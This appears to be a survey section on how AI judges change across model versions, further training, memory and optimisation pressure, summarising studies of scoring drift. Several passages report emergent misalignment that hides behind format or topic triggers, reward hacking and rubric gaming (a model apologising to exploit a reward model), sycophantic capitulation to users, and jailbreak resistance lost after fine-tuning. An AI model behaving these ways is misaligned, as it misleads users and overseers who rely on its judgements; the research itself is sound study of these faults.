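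*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that a judge pinned to one version can still give different verdicts on the same comparison. Four judges ran at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform and decided whether answers from ten chatbots were better than a reference answer, repeating every comparison ten times. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, any two runs gave different verdicts on an average of 4.9 percent of comparisons in one benchmark and 5.3 percent in another. Across all four judges, the figure ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for the least stable judge.

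Most of the disagreement came from close calls. Among the comparisons on which Gemini changed its verdict at least once, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. A verdict that splits eight to two across ten runs differs in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, or 36 percent. The flips largely cancelled out in the averages, and Gemini's top three and top five chatbots stayed the same in all ten runs. The Claude Sonnet judges were noisier, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the pairs of runs.

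Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. A likely cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, and how it groups them affects how it rounds numbers. The judges were "pinned", here meaning that the service reported the same version throughout, but the provider could still have altered something without changing the version number.

The study treats the ten runs as interchangeable. It measures noise around a judge's usual verdict, so it doesn't show whether that verdict gets worse over the years. That noise is still a useful baseline for comparing versions. We can attribute a difference between two versions to the replacement only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version.

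### Three ways a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of change that an average score mixes together. In their model, a judge gives item $x$ the score

$$s(x) = g(w \cdot z(x) + b).$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of item $x$ on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w$ set how much each criterion counts, $b$ raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and $g$ converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change $b$, $w$ or $g$.

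Suppose the old judge adds soundness and novelty, so $w = (1, 1)$, $b = 0$ and $g$ changes nothing. Paper A has soundness 4 and novelty 2, paper B has 2 and 3, and paper C has 3 and 3.

| Paper | Old score | Origin moved: $b = 1$ | Order changed: $w = (0.5, 1.5)$ | Resolution lost: $g$ almost flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Calibration means fitting a rule that converts one version's scores to the other's scale. For example, if the only change is that the new version scores everything one point higher, adding one to the old scores makes them comparable with the new ones.

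Calibration can't fully work when the new judge ranks items in a different order. Paper B used to score below paper A and now scores above it. Papers A and C used to have the same score and now have different ones, so no rule for converting old scores into new ones can get both right. The user has to either rescore all the items with the new judge or keep using the old one.

When $g$ is almost flat, every paper gets a 6 after rounding. No conversion can recover the differences between papers, and Zhang and Yang recommend against using the new judge for that task. They also note that nobody can observe $w$ directly. Researchers can identify the kind of change from its effects on the scores, but not which criteria gained or lost importance.

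### What three replacements did

To see which of these changes happen in practice, Zhang and Yang collected 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already scored the papers' soundness. Three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, then scored the proposals. Before each stage, the researchers locked their prompts, analysis code and criteria so that they could not change any of these after seeing the judges' output.

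They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 clean ones and 12 with known flaws. In the table, "separation" is the gap between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group. Changes in the average score are in standard deviations (SD).

| Replacement | Change on anchors | Change on other proposals | Separation | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
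| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's newer version was clearly more lenient than its predecessor, although many people who plan such replacements expect newer judges to be stricter. The small change for Gemma on ordinary proposals could be chance. Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash.

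Qwen's scores mostly shifted together, whereas Mistral's lost resolution, with 93 percent falling on a single value. Mistral's comments remained specific to each proposal, and on average it listed more defects for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones, which the old version did not. Only the final score had become uninformative, so someone who read only the comments would not have known that anything was wrong. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the spread of scores on the anchors rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for the old version. A user could therefore repair part of the damage without changing the model's weights.

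Only part of the 59 percent turnover in Mistral's selection came from replacing the old version, because that version was already inconsistent. When it scored the same proposals a second time, 38 percent of the proposals in its top 30 percent changed. After allowing for such noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 14 percentage points of turnover to the change of version for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

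Gemma had the largest real change in how it ranked proposals, although its average score barely moved. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Shifting all scores by the same amount would have widened the gap between versions for one of these groups. The unadjusted old scores predicted the new scores better than any conversion rule fitted on Gemma's anchors. But for the GPT pair, calibration on the 48 anchors reduced pass/fail disagreement from 33 to 19 percent.

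Results on one kind of document also did not carry over to another. On code review, the two Qwen versions gave almost the same average score. The new Mistral still worked on code review but was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one.

### Twenty models on papers under review

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* examines version shift in commercial models acting as conference reviewers. In November 2026, twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference had decided on them. The timing matters because models remember older papers, so a test on those would partly measure memory. Given only the titles of decided papers, Claude Opus 5.5 offered a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers it claimed to recognise, although its record on similar papers suggested it would accept about five.

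The models used the conference's scale from 1 to 4, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, favoured accepting 62 percent of 183 randomly drawn submissions, and Opus 5.5, from September, favoured accepting 10 percent. On 60 submissions, the share fell from 68 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These are drops of 52 and 53 percentage points, and no paper moved up in either comparison. A criterion of a drop of at least 25 points was registered before the models reviewed these papers. Noise can't explain the result, since a second run of the same version on 22 to 24 papers changed whether it favoured acceptance for at most five of them.

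Neither pair is typical of every update. Three other Opus versions came out between 4.6 and 5.5. In eleven comparisons of consecutive generations on a smaller sample, the accept share fell by 25 to 71 percentage points in six and changed by 12 points or less in five. OpenAI's models had low accept shares in every generation, between 0 and 29 percent.

A venue might try to fix the scale by stating it in the instructions. When the prompt included an acceptance rate of about 30 percent and an instruction to rate accordingly, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12 percent and Opus 4.6 rose to 92 percent. The gap between them grew from 68 points to 79 on that sample.

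### Where the change comes from

A newer version of a judge may give different judgements because it has more knowledge. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. If missing knowledge caused the gap between the versions, the list should have closed much of it. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.14 SD or more. Lists of irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much, so the small effect probably came from the format.

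The facts were deliberately neutral, though, and covered only about 5 percent of the flaws human reviewers had found, while lists of actual defects covered 29 percent. These lists narrowed the gap for Qwen but had no clear effect in a preregistered repeat with Mistral. Expert-chosen background information might still work better than these machine-made lists.

For the conference papers, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* separates the written critique from the score. The author removed every score and recommendation from the two Opus versions' reviews, then had each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. The table gives the share of 57 papers rated on the accept side.

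| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their original reviews of these papers, Opus 4.6 had accepted 58 percent and Opus 5.5 had accepted 14 percent, a gap of 44 points. The table allows a breakdown of that gap:

- Replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowers the share by 25 points with the old scorer and 37 with the new one, or 31 on average.
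- Replacing the old scorer with the new one raises the share by 19 points on the old critiques and 7 on the new ones, or 13 on average.
- In its original reviews, Opus 4.6 accepted 33 points more than when it rated its own critiques. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points, which leaves a further drop of 26.

The three parts add up to the gap, since $-31 + 13 - 26 = -44$. The new version wrote more damaging critiques, and its final verdicts stayed closer to them, so it was not just applying a stricter pass mark to the same assessment. The scorer's part depends on what the scorer is given. In a test on 22 papers where the scorer also had the paper, Opus 5.5 was the stricter scorer by 14 points.

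The new critiques were more damaging partly because they listed more faults. After another model had rewritten all the critiques in neutral language, the median critique by Opus 5.5 named 27 weaknesses and the median one by Opus 4.6 named 12. For 30 of the papers, GPT-6.1 Sol checked these points against the paper's text and judged that it supported 83 percent of those from Opus 5.5 and 87 percent of those from Opus 4.6. If those judgements are right, Opus 5.5 found roughly twice as many real weaknesses. This doesn't show that the papers deserved rejection, because almost any paper has real weaknesses and a reviewer has to decide which ones are serious.

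Zhang and Yang found a similar pattern when they used a separate model to compare the old and new written reasons for scores that had moved by at least one point. The reasons had the same substance in 46 percent of cases for Qwen, 19 percent for Gemma and 16 percent for Mistral. In the other cases, the assessment had changed as well as the score. No person checked the model's comparisons, so the percentages are rough.

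### Whether the new verdicts are worse

A large shift in verdicts can occur whether the new judge is better, worse or equally good. Finding out which requires comparing the verdicts with an outside standard, which for conference papers is usually human reviews.

Human reviewers often disagree with one another. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 with three reviews each, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. The correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores that Baumann and colleagues reported looks less bad by comparison, although it comes from different data.

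*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* uses the same comparison as a baseline for the models. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's estimate of each paper's percentile (its rank among all submissions) had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating from two human reviewers, while a third human's rating had a correlation of 0.23. On 119 papers, the correlations were 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for the third human.

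These models may therefore rank papers at least as well as one more human reviewer, but the samples are small. The 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5's advantage runs from −0.01 to 0.42, and the intervals for the other two models also include zero. Some human reviewers may have used AI, which could inflate the agreement.

Much of the ranking stayed the same when version 5.5 replaced Opus 4.6. The two versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 between two runs of the same version on a smaller sample. In a larger group of papers that included these 57, 30 percent of human reviews were favourable. By that measure, version 4.6 was too generous, accepting 58 percent of the 57 papers, and version 5.5 was too strict, accepting 14 percent.

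If each version instead accepts the 30 percent of papers it ranks highest, the two Opus versions agree on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their original ratings. But this did not clearly bring either version closer to the human ratings. Calibrating judges this way can make them agree with each other while both remain wrong about the same papers.

Gemma is a clearer case of a shift that improved the judge. Replacing the old version with the new one reordered the proposals more than any other replacement did, beyond what noise would explain, and produced the judge closest to the human reviewers. The new version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open models in the study by Zhang and Yang. The new Qwen was better than the old one in at least one respect. When the researchers gave the judges a clean proposal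 with a list of another proposal's defects attached, the old version lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new version by only 0.30.

In the essay study, Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on 977 Portuguese school essays, which the judges marked out of 1,000. All five shifts in average score were larger than chance would explain. The table also gives two measures of how well each judge matched the human marks, weighted kappa and correlation. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences most, so being too strict lowers a judge's kappa but not its correlation.

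| Replacement | Change in average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

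Kappa clearly rose in two of the five replacements and fell in two. Correlation stayed the same or rose slightly in all five, so the drop in kappa for Sonnet 4.6 probably reflects its strictness more than any loss of ability to tell good essays from bad. The strictness would still hurt students, because a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average score fall by 133 points even if the writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, though the result for any one school was typically off by about 7 points.

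ICLR's decisions, due on 16 December 2026, will give the conference study another standard for assessing the models. The author has registered tests of whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as well as a single human's first rating does. Another registered test asks whether the old and new versions separate accepted from rejected papers equally well. If they do, the drop of more than 50 points in accept share will look like a change of scale with little effect on the ranking. However, because human reviews influence the decisions, the tests can't show whether a model detected merit that the reviewers missed.

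### What this implies for a frozen judge

Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version would change the strictness of the scores while agreement with humans stayed the same. The data refuted this, because agreement also changed in four of the five replacements. Despite its name, the hypothesis was about replacing one version with another, so its failure is no evidence that a judge left in place keeps the same standard.

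Sunkavalli checked whether each version stayed the same during the study by having every judge grade the same 12 essays at the start of the collection, at the day boundary and at the end. These checks gave no reason to discard any judge's data, except for the model that the provider withdrew. But three checks over one collection period can't show whether a version stays the same over a year. The repeated runs in the other studies were also too close together to reveal slow change.

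None of the four studies therefore shows that a frozen judge becomes less reliable over time. If the weights, instructions and software stay fixed, only noise can change its verdicts on the same items. The experiments held the items and the human standard constant to isolate the effect of the judge's version, so they did not test how a frozen judge can become wrong when the items or the standard change.

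The results complicate the idea that regular retraining solves the problem of outdated standards, because a retrained judge is a new version and may use a different scale or produce a different ranking. The new models in these studies differed from their predecessors in many ways at once, so a small update on fresh labels might change a judge much less. But the change in Mistral came from an update that kept the model the same size, so a small increase in version number doesn't guarantee a small change in the judge. Each update therefore needs its own comparison with human labels. Keeping the old version avoids this work, but users of a commercial service can keep it only while the provider offers it.

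Zhang and Yang also ran a small test of whether a fixed judge is easy to exploit. A separate model revised 40 proposals over six rounds with feedback from the judge, which kept no memory of earlier rounds. The proposals gained 0.30 SD when the judge scored them afresh. To find out whether the gains depended on that judge's quirks, they also had 20 proposals revised without its feedback, and a judge from another model family scored both kinds of revision. The scores were about the same, and the results rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 SD or more. A test of this size could have missed a smaller gain, or one that builds up over many more rounds.

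## Experiments on further training, memory and pressure

An AI judge can change because its owners may train it on new examples, and its notes and conversations grow as people use it. Even a judge that stays the same can come under pressure from a person or program searching for outputs that it scores too highly. Researchers study these effects by introducing one such change or pressure and comparing a model's behaviour before and after. Many of the experiments use chat assistants or agents, so their results apply to judges only indirectly.

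### Training on people's verdicts

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The models then predicted people's choices much better. For example, they had favoured the lighter drinker less often than people did, and after the training they did so about as often. They also began to give undecided answers, which none of the original models had done.

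The same method can also make judgements worse. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 1,190 human answers about whether a division of resources was fair. On some questions, Phi-4, an open model, became more accurate only because it started answering "yes" every time. Most people had said yes, so the model matched them more often even though it no longer distinguished fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma 3's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent on questions that involved a comparison.

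Further training can ruin a judge, but fine-tuning has a better record with judges that compare other models' answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested several judges that developers had fine-tuned on preference data, and most gave clearly more robust verdicts on its hard comparisons.

### Faults that standard tests miss

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in other areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This result is known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies and found that each can hide the problem from standard tests without removing it.

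One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training data, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when they added an instruction to format answers as Python code, the rates reached 22.3 and 31.2 percent, even for models trained on data with only 20 percent insecure code.

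The topic of a question can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Another remedy, further training on good examples, worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned with the coding instruction. The original model gave none, so some misalignment remained, mostly on two of the eight questions.

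The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, under an instruction to give obviously incorrect ones. When they repeated that instruction in the test, 21.6 percent of the model's answers to the eight unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With the self-written answers, similar or opposite instructions brought out no misalignment. Developers often train models on the models' own outputs, so the smaller effect is probably closer to normal practice.

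Unlike the models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, these models can fail without a further update if they receive a different kind of input. An anchor set could miss this kind of fault in a judge. For example, if a company retrained its paper reviewer on a batch that included some careless reviews of biology papers, the reviewer might still do well on anchors from physics. The obvious precaution is to add test items that resemble the new training data, including in format.

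### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers who lack fresh human labels can train a model on its own answers. One such method, consistency training, pushes a model to give similar answers to related inputs or across repeated attempts. In one version, the model answers a question three times and then trains on the answer it was most confident about. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens if the model already has a fault. They made 108 test models, each fine-tuned from one of seven open models to show one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs.

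The outcome depended on the fault. Reward hacking, which here means exploiting loopholes in a task, fell in 63 percent of runs, and emergent misalignment fell in 72 percent. Reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews fell about as often as it rose. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, fell in only 25 percent of runs. In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and a sycophantic model would agree even though the correct answer is 6.

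Africa and Mani suspect that the difference comes from how stable each fault is. Sycophantic answers follow a rigid pattern of praise and confirmation, so a model that becomes more consistent produces them more reliably. Reward hacking takes many forms, so pressure to agree with itself makes a model do it less. When they trained models on single answers with no selection, as a control, reward hacking still fell by about 7 percentage points, while sycophancy hardly changed. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to weaken unstable faults, and selecting answers seems to strengthen sycophancy.

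The result looks less alarming for ordinary assistants. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in models that had been through pretraining only (the first stage of learning from text), but fell by 0.2 points in the corresponding models with instruction training. In earlier research, two of the same methods reinforced good behaviour in models that were not sycophantic to begin with. If consistency training mostly strengthens habits that are already stable, developers could use it to make a good standard last, though it would presumably also preserve an outdated one.

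### How much broken models can show

Both studies rely on models that researchers damaged on purpose. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked whether such models hold any stable position at all. They put 175 clear questions to each model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into groups that no single honest speaker could hold together. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the spread is

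$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. Twenty answers that split evenly between two positions give $e^H = 2$.

Leading chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions, while a model fine-tuned on the insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiments averaged about 2.4. When Graham and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model who it was, it gave five incompatible identities across 20 answers. Its score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 percentage points, so some of its contradictions may come from a general loss of ability.

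Such a model's confusion does not make its bad advice less harmful to users. But a 30 percent misalignment rate in a model that contradicts itself is weak evidence of a lasting hidden aim. A judge with broader training may also respond differently to the same examples. In a few trials, Graham and colleagues found that mixing harmless data into the training restored normal coherence. The mixed-data models of Dubiński and colleagues may therefore be more coherent than the model trained only on insecure code, though Graham and colleagues did not test those models.

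### Where trained values persisted

Other experiments start with training that worked and measure how much of its effect lasts. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained to show beneficial traits with a baseline without this training. The researchers fine-tuned both models to give bad health advice. The table shows how much each model's score fell on three broader tests unrelated to health.

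| Test | Fall in the baseline | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with a written specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training mainly limited how far the damage spread. It did not prevent the models from learning the bad habit, since both got worse at health questions. The protection was weakest for compliance with a written specification, which is probably the closest of the three to a judge's task of applying a set of criteria.

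Owners of an AI judge are more likely to train it on a harmless new subject than on harmful advice, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests that case. It compares models given the intended values from the start of pretraining with models given them later. After further training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, every model scored lower on two tests of values, but the models given the values from the start still scored higher than the others.

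The chemistry training weakened the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. About 2 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded before the training and between 20 and 60 percent afterwards, and early values gave no clear protection. However, when the developers added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry samples, the success rate stayed at about 2 percent for all models, and most of the loss on the values tests also disappeared.

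According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues had found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour that models had learned through fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. The results above fit that general pattern on the values tests but not on jailbreaks. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that erased behaviour can leave a trace, since a model whose safe behaviour had weakened relearned it much faster than it had first learned it. This may partly explain why one safety example for every 20 chemistry samples was enough.

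These experiments provide mixed evidence for the insufficiency claim. Alignment training lost much of its effect when developers ignored it during later training, but a small amount of repetition preserved that effect. Such repetition does not correct an outdated standard, and neither does the continued training that Buhl and colleagues propose.

### Long conversations

A judge's context can change its verdicts while its weights stay fixed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and asked again. In the debate and persuasion tasks, the models talked with another model for up to ten rounds about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the reading and research tasks, they read up to 80,000 words by or about political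 and historical figures, or searched for such material, and answered 51 political survey questions. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
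| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The conversations had larger effects than the reading, but part of that gap may come from the choice of questions. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model complied with and another refused, so a model's position on them was open to dispute. Some of the smallest shifts could also be noise, since Ayyagari found that a judge can reverse about 5 percent of its verdicts when run again.

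Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving the models tools and recording which ones they chose. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7 percent of its stated positions but 9.9 percent of its actions. During persuasion, stated positions shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. So asking a judge whether its standards have changed is a poor substitute for giving it the same items again.

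The most stable models in the reading task were GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Geng and colleagues attribute the stability of the two open models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, to a limited ability to learn from long texts. If they are right, an AI judge can keep a stable standard because it fails to take in what it reads, which would also make it a worse reviewer.

A changed position on a moral dilemma isn't necessarily a mistake. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could tell good changes of mind from bad ones. For each of eight models, they selected questions on which another model gave a different answer. The tested model was right on about half of them. It then saw the other model's full argument either as a user's reply to its own answer or alongside its own answer in a new session where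 it acted as judge.

The models accepted the opposing answer in 56.1 percent of cases when it came from the user and in 43.6 percent when they judged the two answers side by side. They gave up correct answers 45 percent of the time in the conversation and about 31 percent as judges. One model, GPT-4o mini, accepted the opposing answer more often as a judge. The models switched most often, in 84.5 percent of cases, when the user wrote only that the answer "should be C", with no reasons, and they then gave up three quarters of their correct answers.

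In every condition, the models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, so the objections did some good. Kim and Khashabi measure this benefit by subtracting the percentage of right answers abandoned from the percentage of wrong answers abandoned. The difference was 24.6 points for side-by-side judging and 17.1 for the bare assertion. If an author disputes an AI review, conference organisers could therefore give the review and the author's reply to a new session as two competing arguments, instead of letting the author argue with the original reviewer.

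Kim and Khashabi tested a single objection, but a determined user may object ten times. *SPINE* (2026) scores each reply in such exchanges from 0, if the model asserts the user's claim as its own view, to 4, if it holds its position and rejects the claim. A separate mark records whether the correct statement still appears, since a model can stop mentioning it without endorsing the error.

### Agents that learn in use

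Closing a conversation removes whatever it added to the context, but some agents save notes about earlier tasks and consult them later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent stateful if it keeps such material, and self-evolving if, while working, it updates its own memory, skills or model components in a way that can affect later tasks.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether memory alone can cause harm. In one experiment, agents received records of past successes and failures and then a new request. Some chose actions that had earned good feedback, even when those actions were wrong for the new request. Without memory, every model's unsafe rate was zero. The researchers wrote some of the records by hand, so the experiment shows that certain memories can mislead an agent, but not how often an agent would collect them in normal work. The researchers note that one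 particular incident in memory can be enough to cause the problem, whereas the harm from repeated retraining built up gradually.

If a system keeps learning, a test on release day describes only its starting point. In Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues' *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere argue that evaluators should study the path a system's behaviour takes. They write the output to an input $x$ as a draw from

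$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x),$$

where $z_{s,t}$ is the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state can include the conversation, saved notes and the weights. In a frozen system it never changes. In others it may reset after each session, carry over through stored notes, or change permanently because the weights do.

Two users who start with the same agent can therefore end up with different ones. Testing every copy after every change would be too expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two other kinds of evaluation. Before release, developers would run the system through many simulated histories to learn which behaviours it can develop and how likely they are. After release, monitors would forecast how a particular copy will change, although monitors calibrated on the original system can go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that these forecasts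 may fail for the same reasons as forecasts of other complex dynamical systems.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a narrower argument about systems whose weights change during use. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, many of them with good reason. Over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. Constant testing might not solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them.

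The Initiative leaves memory and document retrieval out of its argument because an operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. It also wrote in January 2026 that leading models did not yet learn in this way at scale. For now, the argument for studying trajectories applies mainly to agents with long sessions or saved notes. A judge that scores each essay in a new session, with no memory of earlier essays, is close to the frozen system that ordinary tests assume.

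### Optimising against a fixed judge

A frozen judge with no memory can still fail if something searches for its mistakes. The simplest search is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This usually improves quality when $n$ is small, but when $n$ is very large, the reward model is increasingly likely to pick an answer it overrates.

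In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, using a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Let $d$ be the square root of the divergence between the selected answers and the starting model's usual ones, a measure of how far selection has changed the probabilities of different answers. For best-of-$n$ they found that the gain in true reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

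Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and is back to zero when $d = 10$.

These constants make the arithmetic easy, but they describe a reward model that is unusually hard to over-optimise. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion answers to each question. With $\beta = 0.3$, the peak comes at $d \approx 1.67$, or about 43 answers, which are easy to generate in practice.

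The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same problem appears when developers train a model to raise its reward instead of selecting among finished answers. Recent studies of such training show it with other kinds of judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions received its reward from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a separate set of hard health questions, its gold score rose to 31.2 percent around step 240 but was lower by step 600, while its rubric score climbed to 72 percent. A similar run on science questions lost 22 percentage points from its peak.

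A model can learn to exploit trivial features of its reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies higher scores. The model being trained apologised so persistently that the run collapsed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned points for searching, adding citations and using the right format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

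In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), answers became longer and more lawyerly during training. On 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The model had barely diverged from its starting point by then, so an early warning based on divergence alone would have missed the drop.

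True quality does not always rise and then fall when a flawed judge picks the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. This judge still ranks the answers correctly, so picking its top-scoring answer does no harm, however many answers there are. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A judge's errors do damage when they favour outputs that the search can find.

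Optimizing for a score can produce misleading gains even without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi in which a prompt change raised the measured quality of a model's reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at finding defects. By contrast, Zhang and Yang found no clear sign that repeated revision had exploited their judge's quirks, though their test was small.

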